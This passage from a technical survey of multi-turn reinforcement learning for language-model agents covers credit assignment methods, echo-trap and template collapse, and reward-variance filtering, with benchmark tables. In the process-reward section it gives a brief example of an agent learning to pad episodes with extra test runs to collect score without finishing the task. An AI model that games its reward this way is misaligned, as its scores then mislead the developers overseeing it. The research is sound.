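The decisive edit in the first attempt now scores only 0.05 higher than the wasted turn, and the edit in the failed attempt still gets a penalty. Comparing actions taken from the same state removes the effect of earlier events, but later events still affect the scores and average out only if many attempts pass through that state. An example from Feng and colleagues shows the same weakness. In a simulated shop, one agent opens the wrong item, goes back and buys the right one, while another clicks through to the next page and fails. GiGPO ranks opening the wrong item above going to the next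 page because the first agent recovered from its mistake.

Even so, the method improved results considerably. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs, for ALFWorld (a text simulation of household tasks) and WebShop (the simulated shop). The GiGPO figures are for the version that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Model size | Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
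|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| 1.5 billion | GiGPO | 86.1 | 67.4 |
| 7 billion | PPO | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| 7 billion | GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| 7 billion | GiGPO | 90.2 | 75.2 |

The additional calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training step. Removing either the trajectory advantage or the step advantage lowered performance, so the comparison between states supplements the final outcome.

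GiGPO depends on states repeating. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states repeated, partly because agents early in training go in loops. If two coding agents give a variable different names, their files differ and an exact comparison finds no match. When no states match, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. False matches are also possible, since two agents can receive the same error message while their files differ.

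Later methods connect the states to one another. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* merges all trajectories into one graph and credits each action by how much closer it brings the agent to the goal. In the second booking attempt, the century rule led to a state from which the first agent finished in two more turns, so the rule would earn positive credit even though the second attempt failed. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* also builds a graph, arguing that treating trajectories as separate lines produces noisy and short-sighted estimates.

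### Rewards for individual turns

A grader can also score individual turns. This *process reward* often comes from a process reward model, a second model trained to score intermediate steps. Zhang treats these models as a form of credit assignment because they divide a final reward among the steps that led to it.

In mathematics, developers can label a step by generating several continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. If four out of ten continuations succeed before the booking agent adds the century rule and seven out of ten succeed afterwards, the edit raises the estimated chance of success by about 0.3. But each continuation needs its own copy of the project and several more turns of tool use. *AgentPRM*, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, avoids most of this computation by learning its predictions from recorded trajectories, much as ArCHer's critic does.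 *AgentPRM* reports eight times the sample efficiency of repeated continuations.

Other methods in the survey give the scoring model information that the agent lacks, such as the correct answer, or use different graders for different turns. For example, a program can check the result of a calculation while a language model scores a plan. Developers can also penalise unsafe steps this way.

Intermediate steps are hard to score because few have a clear right answer. Whether a search query was good, for example, depends on what the search returns. If the scores are unreliable, the agent can learn to collect high scores without completing the task. Suppose a scoring model gives 0.9 to any sensible-looking test run and 0.1 to the edit that breaks the program. If training adds up the scores, three unnecessary test runs earn another 2.7. *PURE*, also in Zhang's survey, uses the lowest remaining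 score instead of the sum, so extra test runs before the bad edit would add nothing. This removes the incentive to pad the episode, but only if the scoring model gives the bad edit a low score.

### Three sources of instability

In August 2026, Li and colleagues identified three causes of unstable multi-turn training, including weak turn-level credit and *context mismatch*. Context mismatch occurs when the text a model continues from while generating a trajectory differs from the text the training program uses to recalculate the model's probabilities. For example, the standard chat format for Qwen3, the model family in their experiments, removes the reasoning from earlier turns before the model writes the next one, but training programs often reassemble the whole trajectory with that reasoning included.

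PPO and GRPO compare each token's new probability with its old one, and this comparison is distorted if the two probabilities come from different contexts. If a token has a probability of 0.5 in the shortened context and 0.4 in the full one, the ratio is 0.8 before the model has learned anything, which is already at the edge of a typical clipping range. In Li and colleagues' GRPO training, the average ratio rose from 0.89 to 0.97 over 30 steps on mathematics, but only from about 0.80 to 0.83 over 14 steps on search tasks.

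The remaining problem is *policy drift*. If the program trains on short trajectories as soon as they finish, the policy changes while longer trajectories are still running under the old version. In principle, the program could correct for this by multiplying the probability ratios of all the tokens in a trajectory. But small differences compound, so a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a product of about 21,000. Clipping each token's ratio separately limits these extreme values, but it does not produce the right correction for the whole trajectory.

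### Training the last turn first

Li and colleagues' method, Reverse-Turn Policy Optimization (RTPO), addresses all three problems by training the turns in reverse order.

1. The agent completes an ordinary trajectory, and the program saves the environment and the exact context at the start of each turn.
2. The program restores the environment to the start of the last turn. The model writes several alternative versions of that turn, and each alternative earns a final reward.
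3. Each alternative's advantage is its reward minus the average, and the update changes the probabilities of that turn's tokens only.
4. The program moves back one turn and repeats the process with the updated model, which now plays out the rest of each alternative to the end.

All the continuations being compared start from the same state and context, and the latest policy generates each one. For the booking agent, the program could return to the failed test and generate two continuations. If one adds the century rule and succeeds while the other submits immediately and fails, their advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. Random events later in the episode still add noise, and two equal rewards give no signal.

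Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with up to three turns and search tasks with up to six. They compared RTPO with GRPO and *SeeUPO*, an earlier method that also updates turns in reverse order but uses the full history in training.

| Training | Average over eight benchmarks | AIME 2024 | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.97 | 3.33 | 54.52 |
| GRPO | 53.71 | 10.00 | 53.39 |
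| SeeUPO | 57.68 | 20.00 | 54.27 |
| RTPO | 61.66 | 33.33 | 64.89 |

RTPO leads GRPO by 7.95 points and SeeUPO by 3.98. The abstract gives these improvements as 21.50% and 10.76%, but those figures come from subtracting each rival's percentage gain over the untrained model from RTPO's. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the scores correspond to ten correct answers for RTPO, six for SeeUPO and three for GRPO. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the RTPO agent made 613 searches and the SeeUPO agent made 254.

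A second experiment isolated the effect of turn-level credit by giving every method the full history, including earlier reasoning. On four mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 79.13 with RTPO's credit assignment, 78.15 with the best competing method and 76.33 with SeeUPO. Turn-level credit alone brought a smaller advantage. All these scores are far above the 53.4 that the larger model averaged on the same benchmarks after full RTPO training with its earlier reasoning removed. Keeping that reasoning apparently mattered more than the choice of training method.

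Generating new continuations with the latest policy, rather than reusing old ones, raised the share of correct answers on three of four difficult search benchmarks. The share rose from 23.3% to 29.1% on GAIA, from 8% to 15% on XBench and from 6% to 9.5% on WebWalkerQA. Each gain amounts to six or seven more correct answers. On the much larger Humanity's Last Exam, the share fell from 12.5% to 12.1%.

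In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that handled airline bookings, RTPO used 41% more computing time than GRPO and solved 17.5% of held-out tasks per attempt, compared with GRPO's 11.25%. With roughly equal computing time, both solved 11.25%, although RTPO solved more tasks at least once in four attempts (35% versus 25%). With two alternatives per turn, about 90% of the advantages were zero, and adding a third reduced this to 83%. Training was still not fully stable, as the success rate on the training tasks peaked at 56% after 40 steps and fell to 41% after 50.

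Li and colleagues prove that reverse-order training converges, but the proof assumes a separate table of values for each turn. In a language model, all turns share the same weights, so an update for an early turn can also change behaviour in later ones. RTPO also requires an environment that the program can restore exactly, which is possible for an isolated software project but rarely for a live website. The number of generated turns grows with the square of the episode's length, because each alternative has to run to the end of the episode. With two alternatives per turn, a six-turn trajectory requires up to 42 additional turns, and a 300-turn software repair would require about 90,000.

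## The echo trap

Multi-turn training often improves an agent for a while and then undoes the improvement. One form of this failure is the *echo trap*, in which an agent settles into repeating a few responses that once earned a reward, and its success rate stalls or falls. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term, illustrate it with a game in which the agent chooses between two options called Dragon and Phoenix. Before training, the model gave varied reasons based on what the names might mean. By step 150, its responses opened with "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" or a close variant, and gave no reasons.

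Repetition alone does not show that training has failed, because successful training also makes an agent more predictable. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAGEN-2* that falling entropy may only mean the model has become more specialised and confident. If the booking agent learns to run the tests before every submission, its outputs vary less but it still repairs bugs, which is ordinary convergence. It is in an echo trap if it responds to every date bug by adding the century rule because that edit once worked.

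The success rate distinguishes ordinary convergence from an echo trap, because it holds in ordinary convergence and stalls or falls in an echo trap. Entropy can fall in both. An agent in *ECHO: Learning Epistemically Adaptive Language Agents* (2026) converged normally even though its entropy fell during training. It kept asking varied questions and resolved 66.1% of its episodes, compared with 17.1% for an agent trained with GRPO. The spread of rewards can also shrink in both cases, since an agent that always succeeds earns the same reward every time.

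### Four environments

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters on three small games, and one with 3 billion on the simulated shop, WebShop.

| Environment | Task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Choose one of two options, once | 0.15 for certain from one option, or 1 with probability 0.25 from the other |
| Sokoban | Push a box onto a target in a grid, without being able to pull it back | −0.1 per action, 1 for a box on its target, −1 for a box off it, 10 for finishing |
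| Frozen Lake | Cross slippery ice, where only one move in three goes as intended | 1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 |
| WebShop | Find and buy a product that fits a request | Depends on how well the purchase fits |

Each batch contained 128 trajectories, with 16 attempts at each of eight starting tasks. An episode allowed up to five turns and ten actions. Training ran for up to 200 rounds, and the researchers tested the agents on 256 fixed tasks per environment.

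The clearest published examples of the echo trap are the Dragon responses, which come from Bandit. Bandit has only one turn, so its collapse cannot result from interaction over several turns. Dragon was also the better choice, with an average reward of 0.25 against 0.15, so the responses alone are as consistent with ordinary convergence as with an echo trap. Only the later course of the run suggests a failure. The evidence that multi-turn agents collapse comes from Sokoban and Frozen Lake. In WebShop, neither PPO nor GRPO collapsed during 100 rounds of training.

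### Warning signs

In Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task fell sharply at step 40, while performance was still near its best. At step 90, the mean reward collapsed and the gradient norm spiked. After such a spike, even small parameter changes could shift the training loss drastically, and recovery became unlikely.

| PPO run | Spread of rewards | Mean reward | Gradient spike |
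|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Falls sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |

The spread of rewards therefore gave 50 steps of warning in Frozen Lake and none in Sokoban. It is also an imperfect measure of how varied the agent's behaviour is. In Bandit, an agent that always takes the safe option has a spread of 0, while one that always takes the risky option has a spread of about 0.43, even though neither varies its behaviour at all. The low point at step 70 may only mean that the agent preferred the safe option before it learned that the risky one pays more.

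Entropy is even harder to interpret. It declined steadily when agents were learning well, as in Frozen Lake with GRPO. But it rose suddenly and swung erratically when training collapsed in Bandit and Sokoban with GRPO, so a developer who watched only for falling entropy would have missed those failures.

### How the loop closes

Because the agent generates its own training data, a habit that gains probability in one update appears more often in the next batch.

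If one of 16 attempts at a Frozen Lake task succeeds because the agent happens to slip towards the goal, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of 3.87 and each failure −0.26. The update then makes every phrase in the lucky attempt more likely, including its mistaken reasoning. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter agent gave a poor command in Frozen Lake and still earned the full reward because of the way it slipped on the ice.

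Accidental credit of this kind averages out over enough varied attempts. But as the model gives the favoured response more often, its attempts become more alike and the alternatives too rare to appear in a group of 16, so the rewards can no longer show that another response would have worked better. Once all 16 attempts earn the same reward, only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus still change the model.

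Groups in which almost all attempts have the same outcome cause a different problem. If 15 attempts succeed and one fails, the failure has an advantage of −3.87, 15 times the magnitude of each success's advantage. A single unusual trajectory can then have a large effect on the model's update, which may contribute to the gradient spikes under GRPO. However, PPO also had spikes, and it does not compute advantages this way.

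### StarPO-S

Wang and colleagues designed a stabilised version of their method, StarPO-S, to interrupt this loop. For each starting task $s_0$, it measures how uncertain the outcome is:

$$U(s_0) = \operatorname{Std}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0)}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

It then trains only on the tasks with the highest values, by default the top 25%, or two of the eight tasks in a batch. StarPO-S also removes the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times a token's old probability, which lets rare but successful responses gain more probability.

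In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% of the trajectories delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it during the run. Filtering also shortened training because it required fewer updates. Filtering helped GRPO less. Removing the KL penalty and raising the clipping limit each raised PPO's peak performance and delayed its collapse. In WebShop, where rewards already varied widely, the full method made little difference.

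Stable training did not necessarily produce a good agent. StarPO-S solved 20.3% of Sokoban puzzles and 21.8% of Frozen Lake tasks. The same researchers also fine-tuned a model to imitate 1,000 examples from a search program's solutions, and it solved 74.6% and 23%, respectively. The filter removes groups that the agent can't learn from, but it can't supply a good strategy that the agent never tries.

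Later work disputes the removal of the KL penalty. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a common test bed for training methods, mainly using a 4-billion-parameter model. When they added a KL penalty to GRPO in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the success rate rose by 18.1 percentage points. The results may differ because they had already fine-tuned the model on its own high-scoring trajectories, so the penalty kept it close to a competent agent. Drifting from the starting point does less harm to a 0.5-billion-parameter model that has barely encountered Sokoban.

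*ARLArena* also found that training collapsed under tolerant clipping, in which tokens outside the usual range still contribute to the update. Clipping based on the average probability ratio across a whole response kept training stable. StarPO-S raises the upper limit but still clips tokens beyond it, so this result is a reason for caution about loosening clipping further but does not refute StarPO-S.

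### Which trajectories to collect

Wang and colleagues also varied how many attempts the agent made at each training task. They fixed the total number of trajectories, so more attempts per task meant fewer different tasks. They trained the agent on ordinary Sokoban and tested it on other tasks as well. Four attempts per task worked best. On Sokoban puzzles drawn with unfamiliar symbols, the agent solved 25.4%, against 20.2% with 32 attempts per task. On Frozen Lake, it solved 21.5%, against 18.0% with 32 attempts and 12.5% with one. A single attempt can't be compared with others at the same task, and training with 32 attempts per task covers only a few tasks.

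The number of actions that the agent could take in one turn had a larger effect.

| Maximum actions per turn | Sokoban | Larger Sokoban | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 1.2% | 11.7% |
| 3 | 19.5% | 2.0% | 20.9% |
| 5 | 28.1% | 6.3% | 21.1% |
| 6 | 33.6% | 6.6% | 18.4% |
| 7 | 22.3% | 3.9% | 19.5% |

Since an episode had at most five turns, an agent with one action per turn could make only five moves, too few for many puzzles. Wang and colleagues suggest that seven actions per turn introduce noisy transitions and dilute the reward. Noisy transitions cannot explain the drop in Sokoban, where moves are deterministic. With 256 test tasks, a success rate near 20% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the drop from 33.6% to 22.3% is probably more than test noise. Most of the differences between settings in Frozen Lake are small enough to be test noise.

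Agents also learned faster and did better on unfamiliar tasks when the program collected a new batch of trajectories for every update than when it reused a batch for five or ten updates. Reused trajectories show what an older version of the agent did, and the current one may no longer make the same mistakes.

### Control tokens that take over

*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, June 2026) traced a collapse to a few individual tokens. A tool call has a fixed format, in which *control tokens* mark where the call opens and closes and where the model's turn ends. The researchers used GRPO to train models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark of multi-turn tool use. An episode earned a reward of 1 only if both the final state and the sequence of tool calls were correct.

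The researchers sorted the outputs into four states: correct tool calls, correct plain-text replies, text polluted by stray control tokens, and full collapse. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, polluted replies became more common as training went on. Eventually most outputs consisted of a marker that opens a tool call, followed by the marker that ends the turn. The model's score fell from 3.5% to zero, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 12.5% to 1.5%.

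The smaller model could still use tools, however, as a second benchmark showed. It contained unfamiliar tasks, which the researchers presented in two formats.

| 1.5-billion-parameter model | Tool format used in training | Different tool format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| After GRPO training | 0.0 | 24.75 |

In the new format, both versions scored zero on the multi-turn tasks, and all their points came from simpler ones. Hao and colleagues conclude that training had hidden the ability behind one format without destroying it. The test shows that basic tool use survived, but it doesn't show that the model had learned anything about longer tasks.

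Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning prevented the collapse. When every attempt at a task failed, the program trained the model to imitate a correct solution. This raised the scores to 20.0% and 23.25%. Adding critiques of the failed attempts, written by the larger GPT-5 mini, gave 25.75% for the smaller trained model and 19.5% for the other. Fine-tuning only before reinforcement learning helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the other model's score still collapsed to zero. Hao and colleagues attribute this collapse to a formatting mismatch, because the reinforcement-learning prompts included an empty reasoning section that the fine-tuning examples lacked.

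The remedy left the smaller model more dependent on the format of its training examples. With critiques, it scored only 12.0 in the unfamiliar format, less than half its score before training.

### Wasted tokens and turns

*T²PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues) attributes collapse to *hesitation*, in which an agent keeps reasoning after it has stopped gaining information, or takes unproductive turns until its interaction budget runs out. These tokens and turns still receive a share of the episode's advantage, which adds noise to the update.

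Their method measures the model's uncertainty at every token by combining entropy with the model's confidence in the most likely tokens. If this uncertainty barely changes over 15 or 20 tokens, the program forces the model to stop reasoning and act. The program also averages the uncertainty over each turn. If two consecutive turns have almost the same average, it discards the second and has the model generate it again. The method assigns credit as GiGPO does, by comparing actions taken from the same state.

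The table gives success rates in percent for a 4-billion-parameter model, with the variation across three runs.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.6 ± 4.1 | 77.4 ± 0.6 |
| GiGPO | 73.8 ± 3.0 | 80.5 ± 2.4 |
| GiGPO, dropping groups with equal outcomes | 74.0 ± 8.2 | 80.9 ± 1.4 |
| T²PO | 81.6 ± 0.4 | 90.2 ± 1.4 |

T²PO also needed about 25% fewer turns to complete a task, and its WebShop results varied much less between runs. An 8-billion-parameter model improved similarly on WebShop, from 77.9% with GiGPO to 82.4% with T²PO.

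These results support the method more than the explanation. In WebShop, stopping the reasoning early without regenerating turns gave 63.7% success, well below plain GiGPO. Regenerating turns without stopping the reasoning gave 73.3%, about the same as GiGPO. The two parts improved success only in combination. A fixed limit on reasoning length, which does not measure uncertainty, reached 79.2%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from shorter reasoning in general rather than from detecting when an agent begins to hesitate.

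### One failure or several

The three accounts describe different kinds of repetition: stock phrases in the echo trap, control tokens in tool use, and unproductive reasoning and turns in T²PO. All three can end with every attempt at a task earning the same reward. This explains why their reward curves look alike, but it doesn't imply a shared cause.

The remedies suggest that the collapses have different causes. Filtering out groups with uniform rewards should help wherever a lack of reward variation causes the collapse. It delayed or prevented collapse in Frozen Lake, but in WebShop it added only 0.2 points to GiGPO's average, and the results varied more between runs. In tool use, the models needed examples of correct format. The collapsed output there also doesn't fit the definition of an echo trap, because it consists of two markers that carry out no task and are unlikely to have ever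 earned the reward.

Surveys of the research also list separate failures. *Deep Research* (2025) distinguishes the echo trap from collapse due to *void turns*, which contain no usable action. It links void turns to tool outputs unlike anything in the model's earlier training. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) adds unstable entropy and falling probabilities for the model's own responses. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes another proposed cause, in which successful and failed searches share many of the same tool calls, so penalising the failures also suppresses correct behaviour. Context mismatch and policy drift can also destabilise training. "Collapse" is best understood as a symptom with several causes, and more than one may be present in a single run.

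Researchers don't always use "echo trap" for the same symptom. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a 4-billion-parameter software agent whose episodes became long and repetitive. Its average episode grew from about 36 turns to 76 between steps 75 and 125, even as its success rate rose from 29.7% to 33.3%. Under the definition used here, that was at most an early warning of an echo trap.

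Their attempt to shorten the episodes produced a clearer case. They multiplied the reward by

$$1 - 0.3 \times \frac{\text{turns used}}{\text{maximum turns}}$$

so that even the longest episode kept 70% of its reward. By step 150, the agent stopped after a single turn, every group had nearly equal rewards, and the success rate had fallen from 21.3% to zero. In a version with partial credit, the average correctness score rose from 0.83 to 0.91 while the success rate fell from 24.7% to zero. The same version without the multiplier was still solving 26.5% of tasks after 350 steps. A developer who monitored only the training score would have taken the collapse for progress.

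### From small games to large models

Larger models can also fall into the echo trap. When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, performance improved considerably in Bandit and WebShop but only marginally in Sokoban and Frozen Lake. *ECHO: Prune To Act, Trace To Learn* (2026) tested search agents with 30 billion parameters. With SUPO, a method that summarises earlier turns, the number of turns grew rapidly and accuracy fell to 13.3% by step 50, while the study's own method finished at about 35%.

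The largest related case comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes models of 35 and 397 billion parameters that predict how an environment will respond to an agent. When the Qwen team split each trajectory into several training examples that shared a long beginning, training collapsed quickly. They relate this to the echo trap, and solved it by using only one turn from each trajectory. Because the model predicted observations rather than choosing actions, the case shows that near-duplicate training data can be harmful at scale, but it doesn't show that large agents fall into the same trap.

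The arithmetic of equal rewards is the same for a model of any size, but how soon an agent reaches that state depends on the model and the task. Sokoban and Frozen Lake are close to a worst case, because grids of symbols have little in common with the text that language models learn from, and a tiny model starts with few good strategies to reinforce. Step 40 and a filter that keeps a quarter of the tasks therefore have no special significance for a large coding agent. Pu and colleagues' success on AppWorld also shows that simple training doesn't always lead to collapse.

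## Template collapse

The agents in *RAGEN* had to write out their reasoning before every action, but they wrote less of it as training went on. In Sokoban, the average length fell from 307 tokens before training to 105 after 100 steps and 90 after 200. Wang and colleagues also trained agents to give only an action. If the reasoning was guiding the agents' actions, the agents trained without it should have done worse.

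| Training game | Test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | New names | 100% | 81.3% |
| Bandit | New names with misleading associations | 67.6% | 56.3% |
| Sokoban | Sokoban | 21.5% | 20.7% |
| Sokoban | Sokoban with unfamiliar symbols | 18.8% | 26.2% |
| Sokoban | Larger Sokoban | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Sokoban | Frozen Lake | 19.9% | 19.5% |

In the Bandit tests, the agents were trained to choose between options called Teacher and Engineer, then tested on Librarian and Trader. Reasoning helped there, even when the names suggested the wrong option. In the Sokoban tests it made almost no difference, except on puzzles with unfamiliar symbols, where the agent without reasoning did better by 7.4 points, about twice the standard error of that gap with 256 test puzzles. The Bandit agent's reasoning also shrank, from 66 tokens to about 18, but it still helped, so length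 is a poor guide to whether reasoning matters.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward causes the fading, because an outcome reward is the same for a sound plan and a lucky one. In one three-turn Sokoban episode, the agent wrote that it needed to move right and "push the target", which is impossible in the game. It walked into a wall twice and then moved up, which happened to push the box next to the target. It then planned to push "the box on the left", although the only box was directly above it. The resulting detour left it in the right place to finish the puzzle, and the final turn earned a reward of 1. The agents lost 0.1 if they left out the reasoning section, but the penalty did not depend on the section's content.

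### Two kinds of variety

Reasoning can also remain varied and still stop depending on the situation. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues call this failure *template collapse*, and they define it with two quantities from information theory. Let $X$ be everything in the model's context just before it writes its reasoning for a turn, and let $Z$ be that reasoning, without the action that follows. Then

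$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The entropy $H(Z)$ measures how varied the reasoning is across all situations. The *conditional entropy* $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how varied it still is within a single situation, on average. The *mutual information* $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about which situation the agent is in. It is

$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(Z \mid X)}{p(Z)}\right]$$

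where $p(Z)$ is the average probability of the same reasoning over all situations. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a fair choice between two options is worth 1 bit.

Suppose a test has failed in half of the situations the booking agent meets, and every test has passed in the other half. In both cases, the agent writes either "I should proceed carefully" or "Let me consider the next step" with equal probability. Then $H(Z \mid X) = 1$ bit, but $I(X;Z) = 0$ because the choice of phrase doesn't depend on the test results.

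Now suppose each situation has its own two phrases. After a failure the agent writes "1900 was not a leap year" or "The century rule is missing", and after a success "Everything passes" or "The repair is finished". The conditional entropy is still 1 bit, but the phrase now identifies the situation, so the mutual information is also 1 bit. The usual entropy measures track conditional entropy, so a developer who monitors only those cannot tell these two agents apart.

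Combining high and low values of the two quantities gives four regimes, and the same example can illustrate all of them.

| Regime | Phrases the agent uses | $H(Z \mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ | $H(Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | Two for each situation, none shared | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Template collapse | The same two in both situations | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Compressed reasoning | One for each situation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
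| Low-entropy collapse | The same one in both situations | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total entropy also does not distinguish template collapse from compressed reasoning, in which the agent still responds to its situation, because it is 1 bit in both cases. The repeated Dragon responses of the echo trap are closest to low-entropy collapse, since even their wording barely varies. Template collapse describes only the agent's reasoning. An agent with generic reasoning can still act well because it chooses each action from the whole context, not just from its written reasoning.

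### Matching reasoning to its situation

Nobody can calculate the exact mutual information for passages hundreds of tokens long, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a retrieval test. For each piece of reasoning in a training batch, they compute the probability the model assigns to that text in every situation in the batch, then guess that it came from the situation where the probability is highest. If the reasoning is entirely generic, the guesses are no better than chance, which is 1.6% with 64 situations.

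A continuous version of the test compares the text's log-probability in its true situation with the log of its average probability over all $P$ situations:

$$\frac{1}{|Z|}\left[\log p_\theta(Z \mid X_{\text{true}}) - \log \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} p_\theta(Z \mid X_j)\right]$$

Dividing by the length $|Z|$ gives a value per token. If we treat each of the booking agent's phrases as one token, a phrase that belongs to only one situation has a probability of 0.5 there and 0 in the other. Its average probability is 0.25, so it scores $\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$ bit. A shared phrase has a probability of 0.5 in both situations and scores 0.

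In ordinary training of a 3-billion-parameter model, retrieval accuracy fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Format checks would not have revealed the problem, because some runs had near-perfect formatting but low mutual information.

Wang and colleagues then calculated rank correlations with the success rate across runs with different settings. The correlation was +0.39 for the best measure of mutual information and between −0.11 and −0.14 for the entropy measures. A correlation of 0.39 is moderate and accounts for about 15% of the variation in the ranks. Some of it may come from the choice of runs, which differed partly in how strongly they applied a filter that tends to raise both mutual information and success.

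Retrieval accuracy and success were only loosely connected in individual Sokoban runs. One run, which selected its training tasks by the length of the reasoning, had the highest retrieval accuracy in the comparison, 91%, but it never solved more than 16% of the puzzles, and at some point its success rate fell below 1%. The most successful run solved 45% and had the lowest retrieval accuracy, 36%. One reason may be that text can match its situation by repeating it. A coding agent that copied the error message into every turn would do well on the retrieval test whether or not it used the message.

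### Why reasoning becomes generic

Wang and colleagues explain template collapse by the balance of forces within each update. For a task $x$, they prove that

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R \mid x)}\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\|^2\right]}$$

The left side is the size of the *task gradient*, the part of the update that comes from the reward. If every attempt at a task earns nearly the same reward, the variance is close to zero and the task gradient must be small, but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus do not shrink. When Wang and colleagues sorted tasks into six groups by reward variance, the task gradient was larger in each higher-variance group, while the gradient from the other two terms was about equal in all six.

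In tasks with low variance, therefore, most of the update is unrelated to solving the task. It favours varied text that resembles the reference model's, whether or not it fits the situation. Wang and colleagues argue that many such updates gradually replace specific reasoning with generic phrases. They also prove that if a fraction $\alpha$ of the reasoning comes from a template common to all situations, the mutual information falls to at most $1-\alpha$ times its earlier value, so if 30% comes from a template, at most 70% of the mutual information remains.

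To test the explanation, they sorted each batch of Sokoban tasks into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate agent on each quarter.

| Reward variance of training tasks | Success rate | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

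The paper describes both success and mutual information as falling steadily, but success falls in a single step between the second and third quarters. The differences between the first and second quarters, and between the third and fourth, are small enough to be noise with 512 test puzzles. The agents for the best and worst quarters had similar entropy, though the best solved almost twice as many puzzles. The experiment supports the link between reward variance and mutual information. It is weaker evidence that generic reasoning lowers success, because an agent learns little when rewards are equal, however it reasons.

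The role of the KL penalty is also less clear than the explanation suggests. The penalty pulls the model towards a reference model whose reasoning still depends on the situation, and Wang and colleagues argue in an appendix that a policy close enough to its reference must have similar mutual information. In the appendix's training curves, runs with KL or entropy regularisation kept their mutual information, as filtered runs did, while the unfiltered baseline lost it. If these terms erased the dependence on the situation, they should have made mutual information fall further.

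GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so low variance does not shrink the advantages unless the rewards are exactly equal. Suppose four attempts at a Sokoban puzzle all fail, two after nine actions and two after ten. With a penalty of 0.1 per action, the rewards are −0.9, −0.9, −1.0 and −1.0, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. A group with two successes and two failures would have the same advantages, but here they reflect only one extra action.

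### Selecting tasks by reward variance

The remedy in *RAGEN-2* resembles the filter in StarPO-S, but the number of tasks it keeps can change from batch to batch. The program ranks the tasks by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for 90% of the batch's total variance. If eight tasks have variances of 5, 4, 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the total is 12. The first three add up to 11, which is more than 90%, so the program trains on those three. As the agent improves and more tasks end the same way on every attempt, the filter keeps fewer of them.

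The table gives the highest success rate, in percent, that a 3-billion-parameter model reached during training. MetaMathQA consists of mathematics questions, and in Countdown the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Frozen Lake was much easier than in *RAGEN*, because only 2% of moves went in a direction the model had not chosen.

| Training | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown | Average |
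|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 | 67.0 | 92.6 | 97.9 | 67.6 |
| PPO with filter | 28.9 | 77.9 | 93.2 | 97.9 | 74.5 |
| GRPO | 12.1 | 70.9 | 91.2 | 95.7 | 67.5 |
| GRPO with filter | 21.1 | 67.9 | 92.4 | 97.9 | 69.8 |

With PPO, the average rose by 6.9 points, nearly all of it from the two games. With GRPO, the four changes average about 2.4 points, although the paper reports 3.7. The filter also raised the average for PPO-trained models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, by 4 to 5.5 points. The program computed updates for fewer trajectories, which cut the time for each Sokoban step by 26% to 41%.

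Filtering stops working when outcomes depend mostly on luck. Wang and colleagues varied the randomness of moves in Frozen Lake from 0% to 100%. The filter had a clear advantage up to 50% and almost none at 80% and above. If the agent succeeds at a task half the time whatever it does, the task's reward variance is at its maximum, so the filter would rank it first even though the agent can learn nothing from it.

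The filter also needs tasks whose variances differ. In one Frozen Lake experiment with GRPO, all tasks had similar variances, so the filter discarded useful data and success fell by 5 points. Wang and colleagues suggest checking the spread of variances in a single batch before deciding whether to filter, but they base this advice on only three settings.

### Reading reasoning as evidence

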